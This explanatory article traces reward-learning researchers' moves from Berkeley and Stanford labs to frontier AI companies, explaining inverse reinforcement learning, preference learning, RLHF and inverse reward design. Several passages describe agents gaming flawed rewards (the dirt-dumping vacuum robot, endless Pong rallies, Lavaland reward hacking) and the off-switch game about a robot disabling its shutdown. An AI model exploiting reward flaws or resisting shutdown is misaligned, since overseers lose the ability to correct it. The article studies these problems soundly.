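# The movement of academic reward-learning researchers into frontier AI companies since 2022

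## Reward learning in universities before 2022, and why companies began to hire for it

Reward learning studies how a machine can use people's choices, corrections and demonstrations to infer what they want. The machine infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number according to how good it is for the people concerned. Researchers built much of the field in university laboratories, especially at Berkeley and Stanford. Many of them came from human-robot interaction, which designs robots to work with and around people. After 2022, a good number of them joined frontier developers, the companies that train or compete to train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon).

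### The badly specified reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behaviour, or "policy", to maximise the total. A designer has to decide what earns the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Suppose it earns one point per gram and the room holds ten grams. A robot that cleans the room and stops earns ten points. A robot that dumps the dirt back onto the carpet and cleans it up again earns twenty, and it can keep adding ten points this way until its battery runs out. Dumping and re-cleaning is therefore the best policy under that reward. The program is working correctly, but the designer wanted a clean floor and specified a reward for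 collecting dirt.

A vacuum cleaner's reward is easy to fix by rewarding the state of the floor instead of the act of cleaning, but rewards are harder to fix when many things matter at once. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the curb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to keep changing lanes, and a hand-written reward needs an exact weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither believed he could specify those weights with confidence. They reported that in practice engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

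### Inverse reinforcement learning

The first university approach was to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as finding the reward function that someone's behaviour maximises, given observations of them acting well. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. As a rule of thumb, they preferred a reward function that fits the observed behaviour and under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

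Abbeel and Ng, then at Stanford, found a way to imitate an expert without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the car's lane and its distance from the nearest other car, with only the weights unknown. A policy's score then depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates over time. So a policy that accumulates the same amounts as the expert must get the same score, whatever the true weights are.

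Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It looks for the reward weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is negligible. They proved that this ends after a limited number of rounds with performance close to the expert's. They also stated that the final weights need not be the expert's own.

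The two researchers tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible, and the program picked up every style. The weight it gave to collisions was about −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the destructive one. These results suggest that the method works, and they show that it copies the driver's aims even when those aims are harmful. The researchers chose the final policies by inspection and judged the match by eye, because they had no true reward to score against.

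Later versions of inverse reinforcement learning assumed only that the demonstrator is more likely to take better actions than worse ones, not that they always take the best one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), written at Berkeley, called one of these methods, maximum causal entropy, the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

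### Preference learning

Demonstrations are no use when the person cannot do the task. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot arm with many joints and an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People also struggle to give a movement a numerical score, but most can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference learning uses these comparisons.

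To get from choices to numbers, researchers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a person picks A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If option A has a reward of 2 and option B has a reward of 1, the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, that the person will choose A. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. To learn the rewards, the researcher starts with a set of recorded choices and adjusts the rewards until the model assigns those choices as high a probability as possible.

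But each answer gives at most one bit of information, so Sadigh and colleagues had the machine choose its questions. Their algorithm constructs the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most candidate rewards. In a simulated driving task, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose questions this way. At Stanford, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combined demonstrations with comparisons in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, arguing that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics and that comparisons alone are slow.

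The result is harder to interpret when the comparisons come from many people. Suppose seven raters in ten firmly prefer A and the other three firmly prefer B. The fitted model gives a gap of about 0.85 in A's favour, a mild preference that none of the ten holds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses voting theory to explain that pooling comparisons from people who differ amounts to choosing a rule for aggregating their preferences, whether or not anyone meant to choose one. This matters much more in a product with millions of users than it did with one user and one robot.

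### Assistance games

Both of these approaches treat the person as a source of data. In 2016, the year Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues there proposed a model in which the person is a participant. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is also known as the assistance game. Its two players, a human and a robot, act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities.

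Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave two reasons why a robot should not simply watch a person, infer the person's reward and act on it. First, a robot that adopts the reward of someone who likes coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself instead of fetching it for the human, though this flaw is easy to fix. Second, efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach, because someone who makes coffee quickly and silently never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate.

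The paper gives a small, precise example of the second reason. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one.

Suppose θ, the value of the other good, is 0.49 and a staple is worth 0.51. A human who thinks only of the current turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, expecting such a human, concludes that θ is below one half, takes 0.25 as its best estimate and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the first turn yields 1.00, but the robot concludes that the two goods are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first turn and gains 4.1 in the second. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes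 that the human acts like an expert working alone, but the best demonstration here differs from the one such an expert would give.

Because the human and robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, and in richer versions to ask before acting, without anyone writing those behaviours in as rules. But the 2016 version was far from practical use. The best joint strategy assumes that the human and robot can agree in advance how to read each other's actions, which the paper called infeasible in reality. Computing that strategy also remains hard, even with the simplification proved in the paper. In experiments over 500 randomly drawn rewards, teaching demonstrations beat expert ones on every measure, but these tests used a small grid and a simulated human.

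### From simulated robots to language models

Preference learning was the approach that grew, and work at companies drove its growth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes training simulated robots and Atari players without giving them any score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better of each pair. A neural network fitted a reward to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and a second network learned to maximise that reward while new clips kept arriving for comparison. The paper compares the fitted reward to a chess rating, where the gap in points between two players gives the odds that one beats the other.

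With about 700 comparisons, the system performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, given in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a ready-made reward function. Atari games were harder, with mixed results even after 5,500 comparisons. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong-playing program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it rallied endlessly. The learned reward captured only part of the goal, and the program maximised that part, as the vacuum robot had done with its hand-written reward.

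Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the basic approach of earlier academic papers on learning from rankings. They also remarked that their set-up could count as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state a preference. Their contribution was scale, which was still cheap at that point. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, which any university group could have paid.

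OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text, first to summaries and later to instructions of every kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the result, InstructGPT. Its recipe became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to human comparisons of its answers. Contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers split these rankings into pairwise comparisons, 36 for a ranking of nine, and used them to fit a reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.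 They added a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained version, because a model that optimises too hard against a learned reward starts to exploit the reward's errors.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF for the success of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the stages after a language model's initial training in which developers shape its behaviour.

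The resources described in the InstructGPT paper help to explain what happened to the university laboratories. The reinforcement learning itself took relatively little computing. For the largest model it used 60 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. But the method needed a model like GPT-3 to start from, along with about 40 screened contractors, staff to write their instructions and answer their questions, and a stream of real prompts from customers. OpenAI had all of these, unlike a robotics laboratory. Lambert now says that training a language model requires teams of tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computing.

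Companies now faced problems that university researchers had already been studying. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, that most comparisons had a single rater because of cost, and that the model reflected the preferences of the contractors and researchers rather than those of humanity at large. People who had spent a decade modelling noisy, inconsistent humans and rewards that fail to capture their intended purpose were an obvious group to recruit. This explanation is circumstantial. It fits the timing well, but differences in pay and computing power also favoured moves to companies, and it does not establish why any particular person moved.

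### Kinds of exit, and evidence that an idea travelled

A university researcher can move to a company by resigning, by taking temporary leave while the university holds the post open, or by splitting the working week between the two employers. Leave and part-time work are both joint appointments, but they affect a laboratory differently, and news reports that someone has "joined" a company often omit which arrangement applies. Doctoral students who graduate into industry have no post to give up.

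It is harder to establish whether an idea moved with the researcher. The best evidence is a direct statement by the researcher or the company that earlier university work shaped a method or a plan. The next best is documented reuse, where a company paper co-written by the researcher builds on the earlier work and cites it. The weakest is a resemblance between something the company does and something the researcher once published.

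In this field, a resemblance between a researcher's academic work and a company's methods is weak evidence that the researcher brought the ideas, because most of the researchers arrived after the companies had learned the central ideas from published papers. In a 2017 paper, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers fitted rewards with the Bradley-Terry model and cited the assistance game, though none of the assistance game's four inventors was a co-author. A company that hires a preference-learning specialist may already have been training its models on preferences for years.

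## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI: where its professors and doctoral students went

News reports cover the researchers who moved, so they cannot show what share of the field moved. CHAI publishes a list of everyone who has been part of the centre, which comes closer to showing that share.

### The centre and its members

Russell founded CHAI to steer AI research towards machines that are provably beneficial to people. He wanted machines that start out unsure what people want, like the robot in an assistance game, rather than machines with a fixed objective.

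In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and his advisers applied this idea to a robot that can disable its own off-switch. According to CHAI's *Our People*, they showed that a robot is more likely to let a person turn it off if it is uncertain how good its actions are. For example, suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once and shutting down are both worth 0 on average. If the robot waits, the person will allow the action when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −10, which averages 5. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

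CHAI is more loosely organized than a laboratory. Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan each supervised their own students at Berkeley, and the faculty list also includes computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan and psychologists who study how people infer one another's goals. Several doctoral students belonged to CHAI while working on cognitive science or robot planning.

### Fifteen doctoral alumni

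In September 2026, CHAI's alumni list included fifteen former doctoral students, along with postdocs, engineers, a former director of partnerships and a former undergraduate. The table gives the dates and posts that CHAI lists for the doctoral students. The early dates are from before 2016 because they cover the whole doctorate.

| Name | Doctoral years | Research | Post listed in September 2026 |
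|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Human-robot interaction, preference learning | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Robot safety, solving assistance games | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistance games | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Systems that learn what a user wants | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
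| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Planning with learned models | Research scientist, Cruise (self-driving cars) |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Ethics and politics of machine learning | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Computational cognitive science | Head of community, FAR AI |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Objectives for systems such as social media feeds | Research scientist, Meta |
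| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Specifying and comparing reward functions | Founder, FAR AI |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Automatic design of training environments | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Lawrence Chan | Until 2023 | Interpretability, learning human values | Technical staff, METR |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Learning with a human in the loop | Technical staff, OpenAI |
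| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Inferring people's preferences | Technical staff, OpenAI |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | How trained models work inside | Research manager, MATS |

Seven of these people left before 2022 and seven in 2022 or later, not counting Filan, whose dates are missing. Three of the earlier seven are professors and one, Shah, works for a frontier developer. None of the later seven is a professor; four went to frontier developers (Milli, Dennis, Watkins and Toyer) and three to nonprofits (Hendrycks, Gleave and Chan).

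Five people in the table work for frontier developers and five for safety nonprofits. Hendrycks and Gleave each lead a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and Gates works at Gleave's. Chan evaluates language models at METR, and Filan works at a programme that trains new safety researchers.

### How much weight the count can bear

Chance could explain why three of the seven people in the earlier group became professors and none of the seven in the later group did. If the three professorships were assigned at random among the fourteen people, all three would go to the earlier group just under 10 per cent of the time (35 of 364 possible combinations). The rise in moves to developers, from one in seven to four in seven, is even weaker evidence of a shift, because if the five developer jobs were assigned at random, at least four would go to the later group about 13 per cent of the time.

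The later group has also had less time to find faculty jobs. Fisac worked at the self-driving company Waymo before Princeton hired him, and someone who left Berkeley in 2024 could still follow the same route. But this explains only part of the difference, because five of the later seven left in 2022 or 2023. By September 2026, they had had about three years or more to find a faculty job if they wanted one.

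CHAI's poor upkeep of the list is a larger problem. CHAI describes Alex Turner, a former research fellow, as a Google DeepMind scientist in one entry and as a fourth-year doctoral student in another. It lists two different current employers for Rosie Campbell, its former assistant director, in the same entry. Among the faculty entries, Abbeel's omits Amazon, and Dragan's omits Google DeepMind, where she now heads safety.

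Other sources support some of the posts. In a 2021 announcement congratulating its new alumni, CHAI listed Hadfield-Menell as going to MIT and Kurutach to Cruise, and Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli* lists the same Meta post as CHAI does. For most of the others, the table is better evidence of where people went after Berkeley than of where they are today.

The people missing from the alumni list could matter more than errors in it. CHAI still lists twenty current doctoral students, seven of whom started in 2019 or 2020. The thirteen alumni with both a start and an end date took four to seven years, so some of those seven have probably finished. One of them, Micah Carroll, is already at OpenAI. The later group also has only seven people, so where these students went could strengthen the pattern or erase it. Scott Emmons, a doctoral student of Russell's who now works at Google DeepMind,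 is not counted because CHAI lists him as an affiliate and gives no dates. Chan is counted but may not belong, since his entry also describes him as still pursuing the doctorate.

Dennis, Hendrycks, Kurutach and Gilbert mostly worked on topics other than reward learning. Without them, each group has five people whose work at least touched on learning what people want. Three of the five in one group are professors, compared with none in the other. The contrast is as sharp as before, but it rests on ten people.

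Three researchers who were not CHAI doctoral students also accepted faculty jobs. Andreea Bobu finished her Berkeley doctorate under Dragan in 2023, having written several papers on how robots can learn rewards from people's corrections and demonstrations. After a year at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, she was due to start as an assistant professor at MIT in the autumn of 2024. Her CV also lists department seminars at twelve American universities in 2023. Such seminars are often part of faculty job interviews, so universities were apparently competing for a reward-learning researcher a year after ChatGPT came out. Andrea Bajcsy, one of her co-authors at Berkeley, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Erdem Biyik, who studied under Sadigh at Stanford and then spent 2022 and 2023 as a CHAI postdoc, went to the University of Southern California.

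These three cases show that the academic route did not close after 2022. Adding only them to the table would bias it, because they were selected for having become professors. Counting postdocs and research fellows would add Biyik to the later group, but also Turner, who went to Google DeepMind. It would add Karthika Mohan, a postdoc who left in 2021 for a professorship at Oregon State, to the earlier group. Four of the eight people who left before 2022 would then have become professors, compared with one of nine afterwards, which is much the same contrast as before. A fair test of Dragan's group would also need all her former students, including those who went to companies.

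According to CHAI's list, its doctoral students went to frontier developers and safety nonprofits after 2022. The few who might have become professors in an earlier period have not done so, at least so far. The list cannot show that companies drew them away from faculty jobs, because it doesn't record the jobs they applied for or the offers they turned down.

### What the recruits work on

Toyer's post at OpenAI is close to his earlier research. He was Russell's student from 2018 to 2024, co-wrote the primer on maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning with Gleave, and supervised an intern who was building a benchmark for value learning. He then joined OpenAI's model safety team and, according to CHAI's *Sam Toyer*, is still interested in agents that can infer their owners' preferences and act on them.

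Watkins also went to OpenAI. Her advisers at Berkeley were Abbeel and the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell. She researched better ways for people to supervise AI agents and pass on what they already know. CHAI lists her as a "member of technical staff", a title OpenAI uses for many kinds of researchers and engineers, so the title alone does not show whether she works on safety.

Dennis, who trained at CHAI and later moved to Google DeepMind, is a weaker example of reward learning moving into industry. His doctoral work was on unsupervised environment design, in which a program builds varied and increasingly difficult training environments so that an agent trained in them can cope with unfamiliar ones. The method changes an agent's training environments but does not address what its goals should be, so his move did not necessarily bring a theory of human preferences into the company.

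Turner did his doctorate at Oregon State and was an intern at CHAI, then a research fellow there in 2022 and 2023. His early research addressed badly specified rewards by having the agent finish its task while keeping its ability to do other tasks roughly unchanged, rather than by having it learn everything people care about. An agent that smashes a vase while crossing a room can no longer do anything that needs the vase, so the method discourages the damage even if the reward doesn't mention vases. At CHAI he turned to how training with rewards forms values inside a neural network. According to CHAI, he is on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, an explicit safety role like Toyer's.

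Milli's work at Meta is the easiest to trace publicly. Milli is in the AI and Society group at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, and works on pluralistic alignment, the problem of building systems for people who want different things. Milli and Lily Hong Zhang were joint first authors, with twelve colleagues, of a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. It presented Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences relevant to pooling comparisons from people who disagree. The paper shows that a researcher trained at Berkeley continued to publish preference research at a company, but it does not establish that Meta trains its products differently as a result.

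### Pieter Abbeel and Amazon

Abbeel went on to build models. After working with Ng on imitating drivers, he used apprenticeship learning to make helicopters fly aerobatic manoeuvres that only exceptional human pilots could perform. He has been a professor at Berkeley since 2008, and his group there helped establish reinforcement learning with large neural networks as a method for robotics.

Abbeel's ties to AI companies also predate the hiring wave. He was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. His doctoral student John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so people from Abbeel's group were helping to develop RLHF well before 2022. In 2017, Abbeel and three former students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang, founded Covariant, which made software for warehouse robot arms.

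On 30 August 2024 Amazon announced an agreement under which it took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's robotics models and hired Abbeel, Chen, Duan and about a quarter of the staff. It did not buy the company. GeekWire compared the agreement to Amazon's hiring of the founders of the AI start-up Adept two months earlier.

The companies did not disclose the price. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that a whistleblower had filed a complaint with US authorities saying the price was $380 million, with a further $20 million due a year after the deal closed. Investors had valued Covariant at $625 million in 2023. The whistleblower alleged that Amazon had chosen this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny and that restrictions on future licences had left Covariant a company in little more than name. Amazon had said that Covariant would keep serving its dozens of customers.

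Abbeel first worked at Amazon in the division that automates its warehouses. Amazon Science's *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco*, which announced a lab for AI agents in late 2024, lists him as "Amazon Scholar, Robotics". Amazon uses "Scholar" for academics who work for it while keeping their university posts.

A year later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that Abbeel would lead the frontier model research team while continuing his robotics work. Fortune (2025) dated the change to 17 December 2025 and described Abbeel as both an Amazon distinguished scientist and a Berkeley professor. Jassy did not say how Abbeel would divide his time between Amazon and Berkeley or whether he would take leave from the university.

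Jassy described the team as the one that "builds the base model", which is the model before post-training methods such as RLHF are applied. He explained the choice by citing Abbeel's expertise in generative AI and reinforcement learning and his role in founding Covariant, and did not mention safety or human preferences. Amazon appointed Abbeel to make its models more capable, though he may well apply what he knows about learning from people.

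In June, Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive above Abbeel's team, said that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). In July, Amazon shut the San Francisco laboratory and cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence division, but said it would keep developing large models, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*.

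On 1 December 2026 Amazon's Frontier Model Research team released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office tasks whose weights anyone can download. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo solved 65 per cent of the software tasks in an internal test, more than any other downloadable model Amazon tried but less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 85 per cent. Amazon credited the announcement to the team as a whole, so the only evidence linking Abbeel to Ergo is his appointment a year earlier, and his individual contribution is unknown.

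The effect of Abbeel's move on his Berkeley group is harder to establish. In September 2026 CHAI still listed him as a professor and Jakub Grudzien Kuba, who started in 2022, as his doctoral student. This suggests he still does at least some supervision, although CHAI's entries go out of date and cover only his students who belong to the centre. Watkins is his only student in the table who left after 2022. She finished in the spring of 2024, before the Amazon deal, so his move cannot explain her departure.

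## Anca Dragan: from a Berkeley robotics lab to head of safety at Google DeepMind

Whereas Amazon put Abbeel in charge of building stronger models, Anca Dragan, who like him supervised CHAI students at Berkeley, became head of a new AI Safety and Alignment organisation at Google DeepMind in February 2024. If academic research on reward learning has shaped any company's safety methods, her organisation is a likely place to find the evidence.

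### The InterACT lab and Waymo

Dragan's Berkeley laboratory, InterACT, started with robots. Edge's *Anca Dragan*, a biography from her time as an assistant professor, describes the lab's work as algorithms for human-robot interaction, with uses in assistive robots, manufacturing and self-driving cars. It also credits her with helping to found the Berkeley AI Research Lab. A later biography, Underline's *Anca Dragan*, adds language models and recommender systems. In each case, the basic problem is getting a machine to act well around people who have not told it exactly what they want.

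Part of the lab's work was reward learning. Dragan writes that the lab learned reward functions interactively, from many kinds of human feedback, "while maintaining uncertainty". One talk on her Underline page is about how rational a machine should assume people are when it learns from several kinds of feedback at once. The same person may be careful when comparing two video clips and clumsy when steering a robot arm, so a machine that treats both kinds of feedback as equally reliable will mistake the clumsiness for a preference.

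The rest of the work was on coordination, and included game-playing agents that cooperate with human partners, brain-machine interfaces that adapt to their users, and cars that share the road with human drivers. The two parts depend on each other. To merge, a car has to predict whether the driver behind will brake, which depends on what the driver wants.

Dragan's ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet, began before 2024. In the Underline biography she says she has consulted for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, for six years, helping it plan how to deploy a safety-critical system that relied increasingly on learning. The biography is undated, but it mentions her Google DeepMind job, so the consulting began in about 2018 at the earliest. The news site Innovation Village called her a former staff research scientist at Waymo, which suggests a closer tie than consulting, though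 both descriptions may refer to the same arrangement.

### Inverse reward design

The lab's most characteristic idea comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017), which Dragan wrote with Russell, Abbeel and two doctoral students. The paper addresses the vacuum robot's problem, a badly specified reward, by changing how the robot interprets the reward rather than asking the designer to write a better one. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended reward, and as good evidence only for the kinds of situation the designer had in mind.

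Their example is an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered, so the value her reward gives it is arbitrary. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into the lava.

The method assumes that Alice has a true reward in mind and writes an imperfect substitute, the proxy, which she checks in a training environment. She is more likely to choose a given proxy if it leads to behaviour there that is good by her true reward:

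P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one available. The robot can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true reward from the proxy and the training environment.

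Suppose, for example, that the training map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. The dirt route scores −4 and the grass route −6, so the robot takes the dirt route. The map has no lava, and Alice's formula happens to give lava a reward of 0.

The robot considers four candidates for the true reward. Three have Alice's numbers for dirt and grass but differ on a square of lava, which they put at −100, 0 and +100. The fourth swaps the numbers for dirt and grass and leaves lava at 0. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one over the grass.

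Under each of the first three candidates, the chance that Alice would write the dirt-route proxy is exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or about 0.88. Under the fourth, the dirt route is worth −12 and the grass route −2, so the chance is about 0.00005. If the robot initially considers all four equally likely, it ends up assigning a probability of almost exactly a third to each of the first three and less than one in 50,000 to the fourth. The robot has learned a lot about grass but nothing about lava, because the three candidates that differ on lava lead to the same behaviour on a map without it.

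On a new map, two squares of lava lie between the robot and the target, and the way round is five squares of dirt. Under Alice's literal reward, the lava route scores 0 and the dirt route −5, so a robot that maximises that reward crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the candidates does the same, because the candidate values for lava, −100, 0 and +100, average to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty the robot has just worked out. Their robot instead samples a set of likely candidates and scores each route by the worst of them. The lava route then scores −200 and the dirt route still scores −5, so the robot goes round.

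Worst-case planning needs a zero point to measure rewards against, because only differences between rewards are meaningful. If the zero point is arbitrary, the robot's choice can be arbitrary too. In the researchers' tests, the best zero point was the average behaviour from training, which makes the robot fall back on roughly what it would have done in training.

Exact calculation is usually infeasible because, for each candidate reward, the robot would have to consider every proxy the designer could have written and solve a planning problem for each. One of the paper's shortcuts turns the task into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. A higher β represents more confidence in the designer.

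The researchers tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland, counting how often the robot ran into lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava made up 5 per cent of the test maps. In the easy version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and inverse reward design reliably kept it out of the lava.

A second version tested reward hacking, in which a program exploits a flaw in its reward. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the test one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that followed its reward literally might head for the lava. The training maps gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the robot using inverse reward design went to the square that both identified as the target.

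In the harder tests, the robot had no lava indicator and instead received 50 raw measurements for each square. When Alice's reward was a simple weighted sum of these measurements, the method still worked about as well as in the easy version. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot began to reason about rewards. The literal robot also did worse with the classifier.

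These results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. But the designer was simulated, the rewards were weighted sums, and the robot could solve each map by explicit planning. The model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged these limits and planned tests with human subjects. They also noted that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expected to address this by having the robot ask the designer questions.

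Two papers from 2018 built on the method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* notes that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of proxies, so a robot can consider that lava matters even if none of the designer's available proxies could include it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot treats each reward as a separate piece of evidence and combines them. This made the designer's job easier and improved the robot's performance. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, where a reward designed in clear weather may fail in other conditions.

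Three of the five authors of *Inverse Reward Design* (Milli, Abbeel and Dragan) later took posts at three different frontier developers.

### The 2024 appointment

According to Innovation Village, the new organisation would build safeguards into current and future versions of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. It would also include a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any task a human can. The first priorities were to prevent misleading medical advice, protect children and avoid amplifying bias. OpenAI had formed a similar group for advanced AI the year before.

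When Google announced the organisation, it did not say how many people it would hire. The trade publication CXOToday suspected that Google mainly wanted to deflect criticism from policymakers over disinformation, a motive that is hard to prove or rule out. CXOToday also noted that the organisation combined existing safety teams with some researchers and engineers from generative AI. Dragan took over people who already had methods and plans, so the organisation's work in its first year did not necessarily originate at Berkeley.

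At first Dragan kept her Berkeley job alongside the new one. One objection is that a head of safety should work full-time, because a company releases models on its own timetable and someone with authority has to be there when a problem turns up just before a launch. Dragan describes alignment, getting AI agents to do what people actually want, as a core problem of her Berkeley lab since it began, so by her account both jobs are on the same subject. This partly answers the objection, though it addresses concerns about divided interests better than concerns about her hours.

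She later took leave from Berkeley. Her Underline biography lists her as an associate professor "currently on leave to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind". Being on leave removes most of the objection about hours, but it leaves the students in her Berkeley lab with a supervisor who has a full-time job elsewhere. Neither account gives the exact date of the change.

Dragan had earlier written that she was "highly skeptical" that current progress could be extrapolated "anytime soon" to general AI, the technology her AGI team was preparing for. Her undated statement is on the Future of Life Institute's page *Anca Dragan*, which lists only her Berkeley post. She still considered safety research urgent, arguing that current methods do not let designers avoid harmful side effects, which could be catastrophic for society even with capable but narrow tools.

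Dragan neither repeats nor withdraws this forecast in her Underline biography. She describes preparing for further advances in Gemini's capabilities and lists catastrophic risks among her responsibilities, but she could do both without expecting general AI soon. Her reason for working on safety never depended on a short timeline. Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, holds a different view, and told staff in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand".

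### Which of the lab's ideas reached Google DeepMind

Dragan's descriptions of her Google DeepMind job and her Berkeley lab overlap a great deal. Her teams at Google DeepMind are meant to help models understand human preferences better and more robustly, to make informed oversight possible, to resist adversarial attacks (inputs built to make a model misbehave) and to account for the variety of human values. This is direct evidence that her aims carried over, but weaker evidence that her methods did, and the case for that differs from idea to idea.

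Learning from human preferences is the most clearly supported aim, but it has the least evidence that Dragan brought it from Berkeley. DeepMind researchers had helped develop the technique by 2017, so the company did not need her to introduce it. She may have improved how Google DeepMind applies it, but a stated aim is not enough to show that she did.

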